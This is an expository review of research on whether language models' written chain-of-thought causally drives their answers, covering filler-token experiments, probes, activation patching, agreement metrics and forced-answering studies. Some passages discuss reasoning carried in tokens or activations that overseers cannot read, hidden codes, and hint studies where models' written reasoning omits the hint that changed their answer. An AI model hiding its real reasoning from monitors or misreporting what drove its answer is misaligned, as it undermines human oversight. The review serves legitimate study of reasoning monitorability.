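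The small transformers behaved as predicted. When filler, random tokens or a template replaced their reasoning, accuracy fell from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%, against a chance level of 1.7%. The researchers also tested Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, on the problem in words. With its full reasoning, it solved 62% of four-step problems and 29% of eight-step problems. With filler or no reasoning, it solved at most 3%.

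Nobody knows how much competition mathematics a transformer can solve without reasoning. He and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller reasoning models by replacing their reasoning with filler. Accuracy fell by between 52 and 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. On the 2024 AIME, a harder American competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 points. With filler, accuracy on MATH-500 ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model, as the argument from capability predicts. But the drop in accuracy did not shrink with size, because larger models also solved more problems with reasoning. These results show that the four models needed their reasoning on most of the problems they solved, but not that every transformer would.

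### When the answer appears

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, looked for the point at which models arrive at an answer. They used small arithmetic problems such as

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters received three worked examples and then wrote out the steps, restating the equations, finding B = 5 and substituting it to get A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token position and layer.

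Before the reasoning began, the best probe for the final answer was right 18% to 26% of the time, depending on the model, and the best probe for the intermediate value B was right 29% to 67% of the time. During the reasoning, the best probes for both values reached at least 93% accuracy in every model, usually shortly before the value appeared in the text. This resembles the gradual pattern DeepSeek-R1 showed on GPQA-Diamond more than the early one it showed on MMLU. The models also seem to have computed mainly what they needed. When a problem included an irrelevant third equation, no probe of Qwen2.5-7B predicted its value correctly more than 44% of the time.

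A probe can fail even when the information is present, since the model might store it in a form the probe cannot read. Kudo and colleagues therefore used activation patching between pairs of problems with different answers. Each patch covered one equation and four layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, patches in the reasoning could switch the answer to that of the other problem, while patches in the question had little effect. The patches that worked were mostly in the latest line that stated a value the model needed. Other models broadly followed the same pattern, though in some the question weakly influenced the intermediate value.

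The researchers kept the text of the reasoning fixed during these tests, so the patches measured direct effects. The result is good evidence that the models took their answers from the written steps rather than directly from the question. It doesn't show whether the models could have answered from the question without those steps. Replacing one block at a time could also miss information spread across several blocks.

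A model this size has far more layers than two additions need, so the limit on serial computation cannot explain why these models worked in writing. Like Xin's planted errors, the study shows models depending on written steps that the theorem does not require. The case against idle reasoning therefore extends beyond the problems the theorem covers, at least for simple calculations in a format the model has just seen.

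### Problems of a fixed length

The theorem describes what happens as questions get longer. For any one length, a large enough circuit could store the answer to every possible question. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, many of them short, and a model with enough layers and parameters could answer all of them without contradicting the theorem. GPT-6 Astra's 89% on GPQA-Diamond without written reasoning is therefore consistent with the theorem.

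Models may also be able to improve a lot before they reach the limit set by their layers. Qwen3-32B was close to chance on four rearrangements when it wrote nothing, but a two-layer transformer trained specifically for the task could track about eight. The comparison is rough because Qwen3 had to read the rules from its prompt, but it suggests that much of what current models cannot do without writing reflects their training.

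The range of problems that models can solve without written reasoning is growing quickly. In competition mathematics, AISI estimated that Astra could solve problems that take people more than eight times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol could solve. This need not mean that Astra can perform eight times as many steps in sequence, because a person may spend half an hour looking for a three-line trick that a model recognises immediately. Astra did much worse without reasoning on sudoku and KenKen, where one entry often depends on several others. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models do more complex reasoning in their activations. If the conjecture holds, any given transformer should still need writing to handle sufficiently long lists of permutations, but ordinary questions may rarely be that demanding.

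### Information without readable meaning

On a task above the ceiling, accuracy has to depend on which tokens the model wrote, but the model may use those tokens differently from how a reader would understand them. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could in principle use words in senses nobody else could decode, but they think current models mostly use words as people do because they learned from human text. Systems that feed hidden vectors back into the model can do the serial work without words, since He and colleagues show that the same bounds apply to a sequence of vectors.

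The text can also include parts that don't matter. A model that needs ten intermediate results could surround them with ten pages of remarks that don't affect its answer. The theorem would still hold, because replacing the whole text would also remove the ten results.

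## The view that reasoning tokens work by something other than their meaning

A transformer may need its reasoning tokens for something other than their meaning. Each token adds a position at which the model can compute, regardless of which word it is. If this extra computation is what raises accuracy, the content of the reasoning is causally idle, even though the presence of the tokens is not. Researchers test this idea by replacing the reasoning with filler text, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300. The filler is the same for every question, so it carries no information about any of them.

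Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but not more in sequence. The model can work on different parts of the problem at different filler positions, then use the results at the position where it produces the answer. But because the experimenter fixes the filler in advance, the model cannot write intermediate results into it, and the number of layers still limits how many steps the model can do in sequence.

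### Dots in place of reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of their 175-billion-parameter assistant with strings of dots of various lengths, up to that of the longest reasoning they had collected. Accuracy did not rise on any of the eight question sets, and it fell slightly on some.

That result left open whether transformers cannot use dots or that model had never learned to. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that small transformers can learn to use them. The input in their main task, 3SUM, is a list of items such as 01, 10, 73 and 27, and the model must determine whether any three add up to zero in each digit, ignoring carries. The last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which leaves zero when the carry is dropped. With dots, a transformer can test pairs of items in parallel. It can add a different pair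 at each dot in one layer, then check in the next layer whether a third item would bring the sum to zero. The answer position can then use attention to detect whether any check succeeded.

On lists of 12 items, a four-layer model got every test problem right with filler dots. Without them it scored 66%, close to guessing, despite five times as many training steps. On a second task, matching pairs of disguised numbers, the best accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. Filler therefore gave about 90% of the improvement that written steps did.

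In theory, dots can help with problems that nest several "there exists" clauses. Asking whether three suitable items exist, for example, nests three. A transformer can in principle handle k nested clauses over n items with about nᵏ dots, one for each combination. But with any polynomial number of dots it can still solve only problems in TC⁰, so dots cannot replace written steps where the serial-computation theorem requires them.

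Learning to use the dots was hard. The successful 3SUM models had trained on a mixture of dots and written-out pair sums, which showed them how to split up the problem. Models trained only on dots stayed at about 71% accuracy on lists of 14. Models trained on examples in which later steps depended on earlier results failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs. Since most written reasoning has such dependent steps, Pfau and colleagues thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

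### Filler text in recent models

By December 2025 some large models did benefit from filler text, apparently without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems. The model got 45.2% right when it had to answer at once, and 51.0% when a count from 1 to 300 was placed between the problem and the answer. Dots gave 50%, and 300 words of lorem ipsum (dummy Latin text) gave 51%.

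The prompt told the model that the filler would give it extra space, and that remark alone might have helped. Greenblatt tested this by keeping the remark and removing the filler. Accuracy was 45.8%, so the gain came from the filler tokens.

The gain from filler is small next to the gain from ordinary reasoning. On the same problems, Opus 4.5 got 90.6% right when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning added about 45 points and filler about 6. The difference in length doesn't seem to explain this gap, because accuracy with filler levelled off, at 51.5% with a count to 1,000 and 50.2% with a count to 3,000. For this model and these problems, most of the benefit of reasoning must depend on which tokens the model writes.

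The effect of filler varies widely between models. In Greenblatt's tests, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o gained nothing from it. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 53.2% to 31.8%. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on exam questions, and its smaller models tended to benefit from almost any filler, which suggests that the benefit is not limited to strong models.

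Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, compared 17 kinds of filler and found that the choice can greatly affect accuracy. Random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on four-digit multiplication when the prompt contained no worked examples, but raised it when there were ten. Lists of fruits or colours lowered a newer Qwen model's accuracy from about 91% to nearly zero, largely because the model stopped using the short answer format. So filler can change how a model behaves as well as how much it can compute. After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-235B used some fillers much more often than others but gained no lasting advantage from them.

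### Inside the filler

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model works on the question while it processes the dots. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for evidence of such work in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One type of question asked for a fact plus a number, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. Another was a chain of small equations with nonsense variable names. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on the first type and from 31% to 61% on the second. Filler placed before the question, when the model had nothing to work on yet, did not help.

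Brauer and colleagues then used a form of activation patching. They took 500 pairs of questions that required adding the same number to different facts, and ran DeepSeek V3 on each question with 100 dots. In the run on one question, they replaced the activations at the dots with those from the run on the other question, which they called the donor. The dots were identical in both runs, so only the activations changed. The donor's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and in 13% of pairs the model gave the donor's answer.

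With the equations, the donor's answer rose in rank from about 236th to about 15th. The model changed its answer in 35% of pairs but gave the donor's in only 6.4%, so most of the changes corrupted the answer instead of swapping it for the donor's. In most pairs the model kept its original answer, perhaps because it could still read the original question directly. The evidence that the dots held relevant information is stronger than the evidence that they determined the answer.

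Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, could also produce useful filler itself. When instructed not to reason in words, it wrote filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%. A model could therefore benefit from the token positions its reasoning provides, even where the words contribute nothing.

But written reasoning doesn't seem to work merely as filler. Brauer and colleagues translated DeepSeek V3's activations into the tokens they most favoured, to see where the intermediate values of the equations appeared. With dots instead of written steps, the values were spread across the positions and ran from earlier to later layers, much as they do when the model answers immediately. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. The comparison covers only one task and one model.

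Baherwani and colleagues found a case that the extra-computation account can't explain. On multiplication without worked examples, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when they prevented the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, including the question. The gain therefore didn't come from working on the problem at those positions. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention, or moved the answer to a different place in the sequence.

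### Training on reasoning from other problems

Another kind of evidence comes from training models on reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem, rather than adding meaningless filler to a finished model. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a log of the standard search algorithm A*, and a correct path. A program could check every line of a log. For some models, the researchers shuffled the logs so that each maze came with another maze's log.

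Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the experiment with computer-generated school maths problems, where a program can also check every step. They trained on problems with up to 15 operations and tested on longer ones as well.

| What the model trained on | Mazes | Maths, up to 15 operations | Maths, exactly 15 | Maths, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |
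| Correct reasoning | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| Reasoning from other problems | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |

In the mazes, irrelevant logs helped as much as correct ones, and more on some unfamiliar mazes. After further training that rewarded correct paths, the model with irrelevant logs reached 99.5% accuracy, though none of its logs was valid at any stage. The model with correct logs reached 89.6%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that reasoning can improve accuracy without having a meaning that people can read.

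Because the logs in training were unrelated to the mazes, a model that imitated them well would write logs containing almost no information about the maze it was solving. Those logs could help it only in the way filler tokens do. But the logs may also have helped during training, for instance by teaching the model how mazes are usually connected. The accuracy figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

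The maths results support the view much less. A model with irrelevant reasoning scored 81.7%, while a model with no reasoning at all scored 87.6%, so the irrelevant text gave no benefit. The 81.7% average is high because most of the test problems were short. On problems with 20 operations, the model with irrelevant reasoning did about as well as one that always answers zero, which is right about 15% of the time. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar mazes changed only the layout within the same grid, whereas longer maths problems require more steps in sequence.

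Partly unreadable reasoning did help. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the words and symbols in the first 30% of sentences in each training example. The model learned to write scrambled openings too, yet it solved 74.9% of the 15-operation problems. The readable sentences that followed may have accounted for most of this accuracy, since a model trained on completely scrambled reasoning solved only 4.8%.

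Even the model trained only on correct reasoning often wrote invalid steps on longer problems. On problems with 23 operations, 750 of its 2,376 correct answers came with invalid reasoning. In 353 of those cases, a model that followed the written steps exactly would still have reached the right answer. In 234 of them the model used a wrong quantity that led to the right value anyway, and in the other 119 it later multiplied a wrong value by zero. A correct answer can therefore still depend on invalid reasoning.

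In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) studied a one-billion-parameter model that first imitated worked maths solutions and then learned by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers. They counted a problem as solved if the model got it right at least once in two tries. After imitation alone, accuracy was 43.6% with correct examples and averaged 13.8% when every example contained an error. Trial and error then raised both figures to about 60%. When the model first imitated eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, it reached 69.3% after trial and error, compared with only 35% from trial and error alone.

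So the model needed the examples mainly to learn a layout. It could have learned correct arithmetic during further training, so the reasoning it wrote afterward may still have been meaningful. Accuracy fell to 13.8% after imitation alone, when the model had learned to write wrong solutions, which suggests that the content of its reasoning affected its answers.

### Switches and dials

Biologists call a cause permissive if it allows a process to run, like the protein in Calcott's example, and instructive if it determines the outcome. Filler is permissive, because adding it raised Opus 4.5's accuracy but the choice between dots, numbers and dummy Latin made hardly any difference. The written arrangements in Xin's letter-swapping task were instructive, since a wrong arrangement nearly always led the largest model to the wrong answer that matched it.

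Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring causal specificity*, use information theory to put a number on such differences. The measure is the mutual information between the values an experimenter gives the cause and the effects that follow:

specificity = Σ P(c) · P(e | do(c)) · log₂ [P(e | do(c)) / P(e)]

where P(c) is how often the experimenter sets the cause to c, and the sum runs over all causes c and effects e. Suppose a question has four options, an experimenter makes the reasoning end in each equally often, and the model always follows it. The specificity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the experimenter uses only two of the endings, it drops to 1 bit, although the model has not changed. Griffiths and colleagues stress that specificity has no definite value until one says how often the cause takes each of its values. For an on-off choice such as adding filler or leaving it out,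 it cannot exceed 1 bit.

Calcott argued that to tell permissive causes from instructive ones, one has to analyse how the two interact as well as compare their specificity. In *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, Bourrat (2019) replied that Calcott had misread specificity and relied too heavily on one aspect of it. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott rejected Bourrat's alternative as unclear and poorly motivated.

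Calcott's approach suits filler well, because filler does nothing without a question. The question determines which answer is right, and the filler allows the model to reach it more often. The dots themselves are permissive, but the activations at the dots are at least partly instructive, since the model moved towards one particular answer when Brauer and colleagues replaced those activations with transplanted ones.

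*Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that reason in abstract tokens, which mean nothing in ordinary language but can carry information after training. Ordinary words could work similarly, like the private shorthand in Levy and colleagues' whiteboard example. Experimenters can look for such hidden codes by rewording the text.

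## The view that the link with accuracy is produced by the measurements

Lanham and colleagues measured how reliance on reasoning changes with model size by checking how often a model's answers with and without reasoning matched. But two right answers always match, so a more accurate model will give matching answers more often whatever its reasoning does. Sceptics suspect that the reported fall in reliance largely reflects higher accuracy.

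### How accuracy produces agreement

Suppose a model answers a question with k options twice, once with reasoning and once without. Each answer is right with probability a, the two answers are independent given the question, and errors fall evenly on the k − 1 wrong options. Both answers are right with probability a². Both are wrong with probability (1 − a)², and then they land on the same wrong option one time in k − 1. Therefore

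P(same answer) = a² + (1 − a)² / (k − 1).

With four options (k = 4), the answers agree 25% of the time when accuracy a is 0.25, 33% when it is 0.5 and 81% when it is 0.9. Agreement is lowest when accuracy is at chance (a = 1/k), so any improvement in accuracy raises it.

The formula is only an illustration, but it applies equally to a model that copies every answer from its reasoning and to one whose answers don't depend on its reasoning. If both are right 90% of the time, with or without reasoning, each will give matching answers 81% of the time.

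Real questions vary in difficulty, which raises agreement further. A model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options has an accuracy of 62.5%. Its two answers also agree 62.5% of the time, whereas the formula with a = 0.625 gives only 44%. Agreement also rises with accuracy on questions without options, where k is very large and the second term disappears. It goes from 25% to 81% as accuracy goes from 50% to 90%.

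Vision researchers had already met this difficulty. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compared people with image-recognition networks by counting the images on which both were right or both were wrong. For two independent observers with accuracies p and q, the expected share is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). At 95% accuracy each, that is already 90.5%, and *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) concludes that such overlap mostly restates accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues corrected for it with a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa:

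κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is zero when two observers agree only as often as their accuracies predict, but it works badly for very accurate models. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), it is undefined when both observers are perfect and always zero when exactly one is. So if a model got everything right with reasoning and made some mistakes without it, kappa would be zero no matter how many mistakes it made. A high kappa is also ambiguous, because the same questions may be hard with or without reasoning.

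### Preferences for an answer letter

*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (Bentham, Stringham and Marasović, 2024) applied the criticism to language models. It repeated Lanham and colleagues' size experiment on the same eight question sets with three families of open models: Llama 2 (7 to 70 billion parameters), FLAN-T5 with the related FLAN-UL2 (77 million to 20 billion) and Pythia DPO (70 million to 2.8 billion). Much of the original pattern reappeared. Agreement generally rose with size in Llama 2, while in Pythia it was high for the smallest models, fell at around 1 billion parameters and then tended to rise again.

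The smallest models had high agreement because they kept choosing the same letter. On a set of school science questions, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model gave the same letter with and without reasoning 99.6% of the time, though its accuracy was no better than guessing. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it scored 100% without reasoning because the right option was always A. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, it scored 26%.

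To correct for this, they asked each model every question twice without reasoning, shuffling the options in between, and recorded how often it chose the same letter. They divided the original agreement rate by this same-letter rate. With four options, the corrected score is about 1 for a model that always answers A and about 4 for one that always finds the right option, because shuffling leaves that option at the same letter only a quarter of the time.

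The correction removed most of the apparent idleness of the small models' reasoning, but agreement still rose with size in Llama 2. The corrected agreement rate was also closely linked to accuracy. Across models and question sets, a straight line based on accuracy accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected rate, compared with 2.5% in the raw rate. The correction may have created part of this link, since better models are less biased towards particular letters and so have a smaller divisor. But Bentham and colleagues also shuffled the options between the answer with reasoning and the answer without, and compared the content of the chosen options. This method needs no divisor, and accuracy accounted for 86% of the variation in the agreement it measured.

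Their Llama 2 results on the harder school science questions, with the options shuffled this way, allow a direct check of the arithmetic. If the two accuracies are a and b, the expected agreement on four-option questions is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/3.

| Llama 2 model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Expected agreement | Observed agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 55.2% | 54.4% | 37% | 52% |
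| 13 billion | 64.2% | 65.4% | 46% | 63% |
| 70 billion | 77.1% | 77.0% | 61% | 75% |

Expected agreement rises by 24 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest, and observed agreement rises by 23. The gap between them stays at about 15 points, which could easily come from some questions being easier than others. Measured in points, accuracy can account for the whole trend. A kappa-style correction, which divides the gap by the difference between expected agreement and 100%, leaves some of the trend unexplained, because the corrected gap grows from 24% to 36%. This growth could reflect falling reliance on the reasoning, or a sharper divide between the questions the larger model knows and those it doesn't.

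Bentham and colleagues advise against measuring faithfulness by how often reasoning changes an answer. They reject the idea that higher accuracy automatically makes a model's reasoning less faithful. That idea would imply that models as capable as GPT-4 reason differently from people wherever they do well.

### Answers the model already knows

Yet giving the same answer with and without reasoning is what we would expect from a model that relies less on its reasoning because it can answer at once. Accuracy without reasoning would then explain the lower reliance, and correcting for that accuracy would remove the effect under study. Bentham and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest that capable models may store in their parameters the information that other models have to write out.

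Boppana and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why a probe could predict the answers of larger DeepSeek models earlier in the reasoning. The same arithmetic affects their result, because a probe that detected only the right answer would predict a 90%-accurate model's final choice 90% of the time. But such a probe could succeed only if the model's activations already carried information about the right answer. High probe accuracy early in the reasoning is therefore evidence that the model already had the answer, which is what this reply requires.

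The reply is right about removing the reasoning, but a model that can produce an answer without its reasoning may still take the answer from the reasoning when it is there, as Xin found with two-swap problems. Agreement between the answers given with and without the reasoning mostly measures what a model can do without it, and is weak evidence of how the model uses the reasoning it has.

When a model gets nearly every question right with reasoning, the share of answers that reasoning changes is almost the same as the model's error rate without reasoning. Mehta (2026), in *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, gave four models 100 school maths problems and counted reasoning as faithful when it changed the answer the model gave without reasoning. DeepSeek-v3.2 got 98% right with reasoning, and reasoning changed 44% of its answers. The inequality linking the two accuracies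 to the share of changed answers puts its accuracy without reasoning between 54% and 58%. Its error rate without reasoning was therefore between 42% and 46%, close to its "faithfulness" score of 44%.

### Comparisons between models

Mehta's other results show no consistent link between accuracy with reasoning and this score. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both got 78% of the problems right, but reasoning changed 54% of GPT-5.2's answers and 27% of Opus 4.5's. The scores alone don't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 may have been worse at answering without reasoning, or its two answers may have been less consistent for other reasons.

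Mehta's experiment mainly tested what happens when a model reasons through a problem 5 or 20 times and gives its most common answer. For Opus 4.5, the faithfulness score rose from 0.27 with one attempt to 0.89 with five, then fell to 0.66 with twenty. Mehta suggests the model was overthinking. But the score is an average over single attempts, each made in the same way, so more attempts should not change it much. The inequality also casts doubt on the jump. If single attempts were right 78% of the time throughout, a score of 0.27 would require a no-reasoning accuracy of at least 51%, and a score of 0.89 would require at most 33%. Both cannot hold for the same 100 problems, so an error in collecting or reading the answers seems more likely than a change in how the model reasoned.

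*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) compares many more models, using a measure that does not count matching answers. Young tested 12 open reasoning models from nine families on 498 exam questions, adding hints that pointed to a wrong option. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that option, and another looked like a leaked answer key. Whenever a hint changed a model's answer, he used another language model to judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

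The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of this variation, with a straight-line fit to the logarithm of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) accounting for only 7%. Two models with 32 billion parameters acknowledged hints 56% and 81% of the time. Accuracy was a better predictor, as more accurate models acknowledged hints more often, with a correlation of about 0.69 in Young's figures. The sample is only twelve models, several of them from the same families, and a second way of judging the reasoning raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Still, the results don't suggest that faithfulness generally declines as models improve.

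Young's measure, however, tracks whether a model discloses a hint, not whether its written reasoning determines its answer. A model could admit to using a hint in text that has no effect on its answer. It could also write a false argument for the hinted option without mentioning the hint, and base its answer on that argument. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) likewise reports that higher accuracy does not necessarily bring more faithful reasoning, though larger or more thoroughly instruction-tuned models may have both. Neither result shows whether better models rely less on what they write.

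Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, intervened on activations instead. They gave school maths problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, presenting each problem once on its own and once after three worked examples with written steps. They then used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a small number of active features, to move features from the run with examples into the run without them. This raised the probability of the right answer in the larger model but had no reliable effect in the smaller one.

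If those features accounted for the benefit of written reasoning, the reasoning's causal effect would have grown with model size. But Chen and colleagues took the activations from the last token of the input, so the features seem to reflect the worked examples more than the model's own written reasoning. Randomly chosen features also often worked better than those that differed most between the two runs, which makes it harder to tie the effect to particular steps of reasoning. Both models are also much smaller than the 13-billion-parameter model at which Lanham and colleagues found that reliance on written reasoning began to fall.

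### Matching before intervening

To separate accuracy from reliance, researchers would need to compare models on questions that they answer equally well without reasoning, and then interfere with the reasoning:

1. Ask each model every question many times without reasoning, to estimate its no-reasoning accuracy on that question.
2. Select questions on which the models have the same no-reasoning accuracy, and check the match with fresh samples, since some questions will have looked easy by luck.
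3. Let each model write its reasoning, then change a step so that the text leads to a particular wrong answer.
4. Count how often the model gives that wrong answer, and compare this with how often it gives it when the reasoning is intact.

Suppose two models, one more capable than the other, each answer a group of questions correctly 90% of the time without reasoning. If no-reasoning accuracy explains the whole trend, the two should follow planted errors equally often. If greater capability also weakens reliance in some other way, the more capable model should follow them less. Matching answers cannot create this difference, because the researchers count only the wrong answer that the planted error leads to. The models also need to be similarly good at continuing from the altered step, or the weaker one may miss the planted answer just because it makes other mistakes.

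Xin comes closest to this design, because the models that could track swaps in writing had matching accuracy without reasoning on problems with four or more swaps, though only at the level of guessing. These problems made up five-sixths of the full set, on which larger models followed planted arrangements more often. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the model with 1 billion parameters followed 27% of them and the model with 12 billion followed 98%.

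Across all 25 models Xin tested, the rate of following planted errors correlated at 0.99 with how often a model's own steps were correct up to the edit. This revives the sceptics' suspicion, because a model that cannot track swaps cannot carry an error through them either. Xin therefore repeated the analysis using only problems where the model's unedited steps had been correct up to that point. The smallest Qwen3 chat model's rate rose from 18% to 44%, so much of its apparent independence from the text had come from failing to track the swaps. Among the 12 models that tracked the swaps correctly at least half the time, larger ones still followed the edit more often, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

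Xin concludes that model size matters even when correctness is held fixed. But a model can be correct up to the edit and still make mistakes in the swaps that follow. When capable models did not follow the planted arrangement, they mostly ended on another wrong arrangement rather than the right answer, which looks more like losing track than answering independently of the text. The experiment shows no sign that reliance on the text falls with size when no-reasoning accuracy is equal, but it is weaker evidence that reliance rises.

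The experiment also did not match models on questions they can usually answer immediately, where the dispute is sharpest. Xin expects models to eventually rely less on short reasoning as they get better at solving two-swap problems without writing. Testing this would require comparing how often models of different sizes follow a planted error, using models that solve the same two-swap problems equally often without written steps.

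## What cutting the reasoning short shows

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning tests only the two extremes. In forced answering, an experimenter also stops the reasoning at points in between and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. If the answer stays the same from some point on, the model did not need the rest of the text to reach it. Some recent studies draw the much stronger conclusion that the rest had little or no influence on the answer.

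### From cuts to a curve

Lanham and colleagues applied the method to their eight question sets. They collected 100 pieces of reasoning for each question, most of them three to six sentences long, and treated each one as follows:

1. Record the model's answer after the complete reasoning.
2. Delete all the reasoning and ask for the answer again.
3. Restore the first sentence and ask again, then the first two, and so on to the end.
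4. Note which of these answers match the one from step 1.

Plotting the share of matching answers against the share of reasoning kept gives a curve that ends at 100%. Suppose that with 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the reasoning, the answer matches the final one in 40, 60, 80, 95 and 100% of cases. With straight lines between the points, the average heights of the four segments are 50, 70, 87.5 and 97.5%, so

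area under the curve = (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.875 + 0.975) / 4 ≈ 0.76

area over the curve ≈ 1 − 0.76 = 0.24.

The area over the curve is zero if no cut changes an answer, and it grows as answers settle later in the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues calculated it separately for each length of reasoning, then averaged the results, giving common lengths more weight.

The same area can describe very different behaviour. It is 0.5 if every answer settles halfway through the reasoning, but also if half the answers settle before the reasoning starts and the other half only at the end.

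| Question set | Area over the curve | Accuracy gained from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam subjects) | 0.12 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (everyday passages) | 0.12 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | +2.3 |
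| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 0.02 | +0.8 |

Lanham and colleagues report little correlation between the two columns. The correlation across all eight sets is about 0.7, but it falls to about −0.1 without AQuA. On LogiQA, for example, reasoning barely improved the model's accuracy but often changed its answer, presumably because it made about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, and replaced some wrong answers with other wrong ones.

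The low area over the curve on ARC Easy is less informative. The model was highly accurate with and without reasoning, so its answers could differ on only a few questions. The sceptics' objection about accuracy therefore applies to this measure too.

### Where long reasoning settles

Current reasoning models write hundreds or thousands of tokens, whereas the 2023 assistant wrote about four sentences. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) forced models to answer after every sentence and kept the questions that a model could answer immediately. The forced answer from Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, changed at some point in only 32% of cases overall. The rate was 81% on maths problems but only 2% on tasks that asked the model to choose a software tool.

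On harder benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond and the 2026 AIME, between 32% and 67% of the reasoning tokens came after the last change. Datta and colleagues saw no consistent trend with model size.

They also found that answers often flip and then flip back within three sentences, about twice per multiple-choice question and three times per maths problem for Qwen3-4B. So it matters how a study decides that an answer has settled. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses the first cut at which the forced answer is correct and counts everything after it as "reasoning theater", including any text that restores the answer after it has gone wrong. Parekh and Goyal acknowledge that whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable is a different question from whether the steps caused anything.

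In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) used a stricter definition. He forced the model to answer every 2,048 tokens and treated the answer as fixed only from the point after which every forced answer matched the final one. Qwen3.5-9B generated 54% of its tokens after that point on a set of hard problems and 64% on a more varied set.

But Lorup could locate that point only because he already had the complete reasoning. When he stopped as soon as three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy fell by 9.2 points on the hard problems and 2.4 on the others. Answers that would last often looked the same as answers the model was about to revise. Continuing to write therefore improved accuracy overall, even though the later text changed nothing in most cases.

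Training can remove some of the surplus reasoning. Lorup trained the model mainly on its own shortest correct reasoning, which cut its output by about a third with almost no loss of accuracy. On the two of his three test sets where he could measure the source of the savings, 86% of the saved tokens had come after the answer was fixed. But when he let both versions reason for up to 80,000 tokens, the trained version solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 hard problems, so some of the long reasoning had been leading to correct answers.

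### The sentence where confidence jumps

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which an answer settles. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition maths problems (MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence, they forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary.

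Confidence mostly rose in one step. For gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Before the boundary, confidence in a different answer was sometimes high and then fell. On MATH-500, reasoning with such an intermediate guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for reasoning without one.

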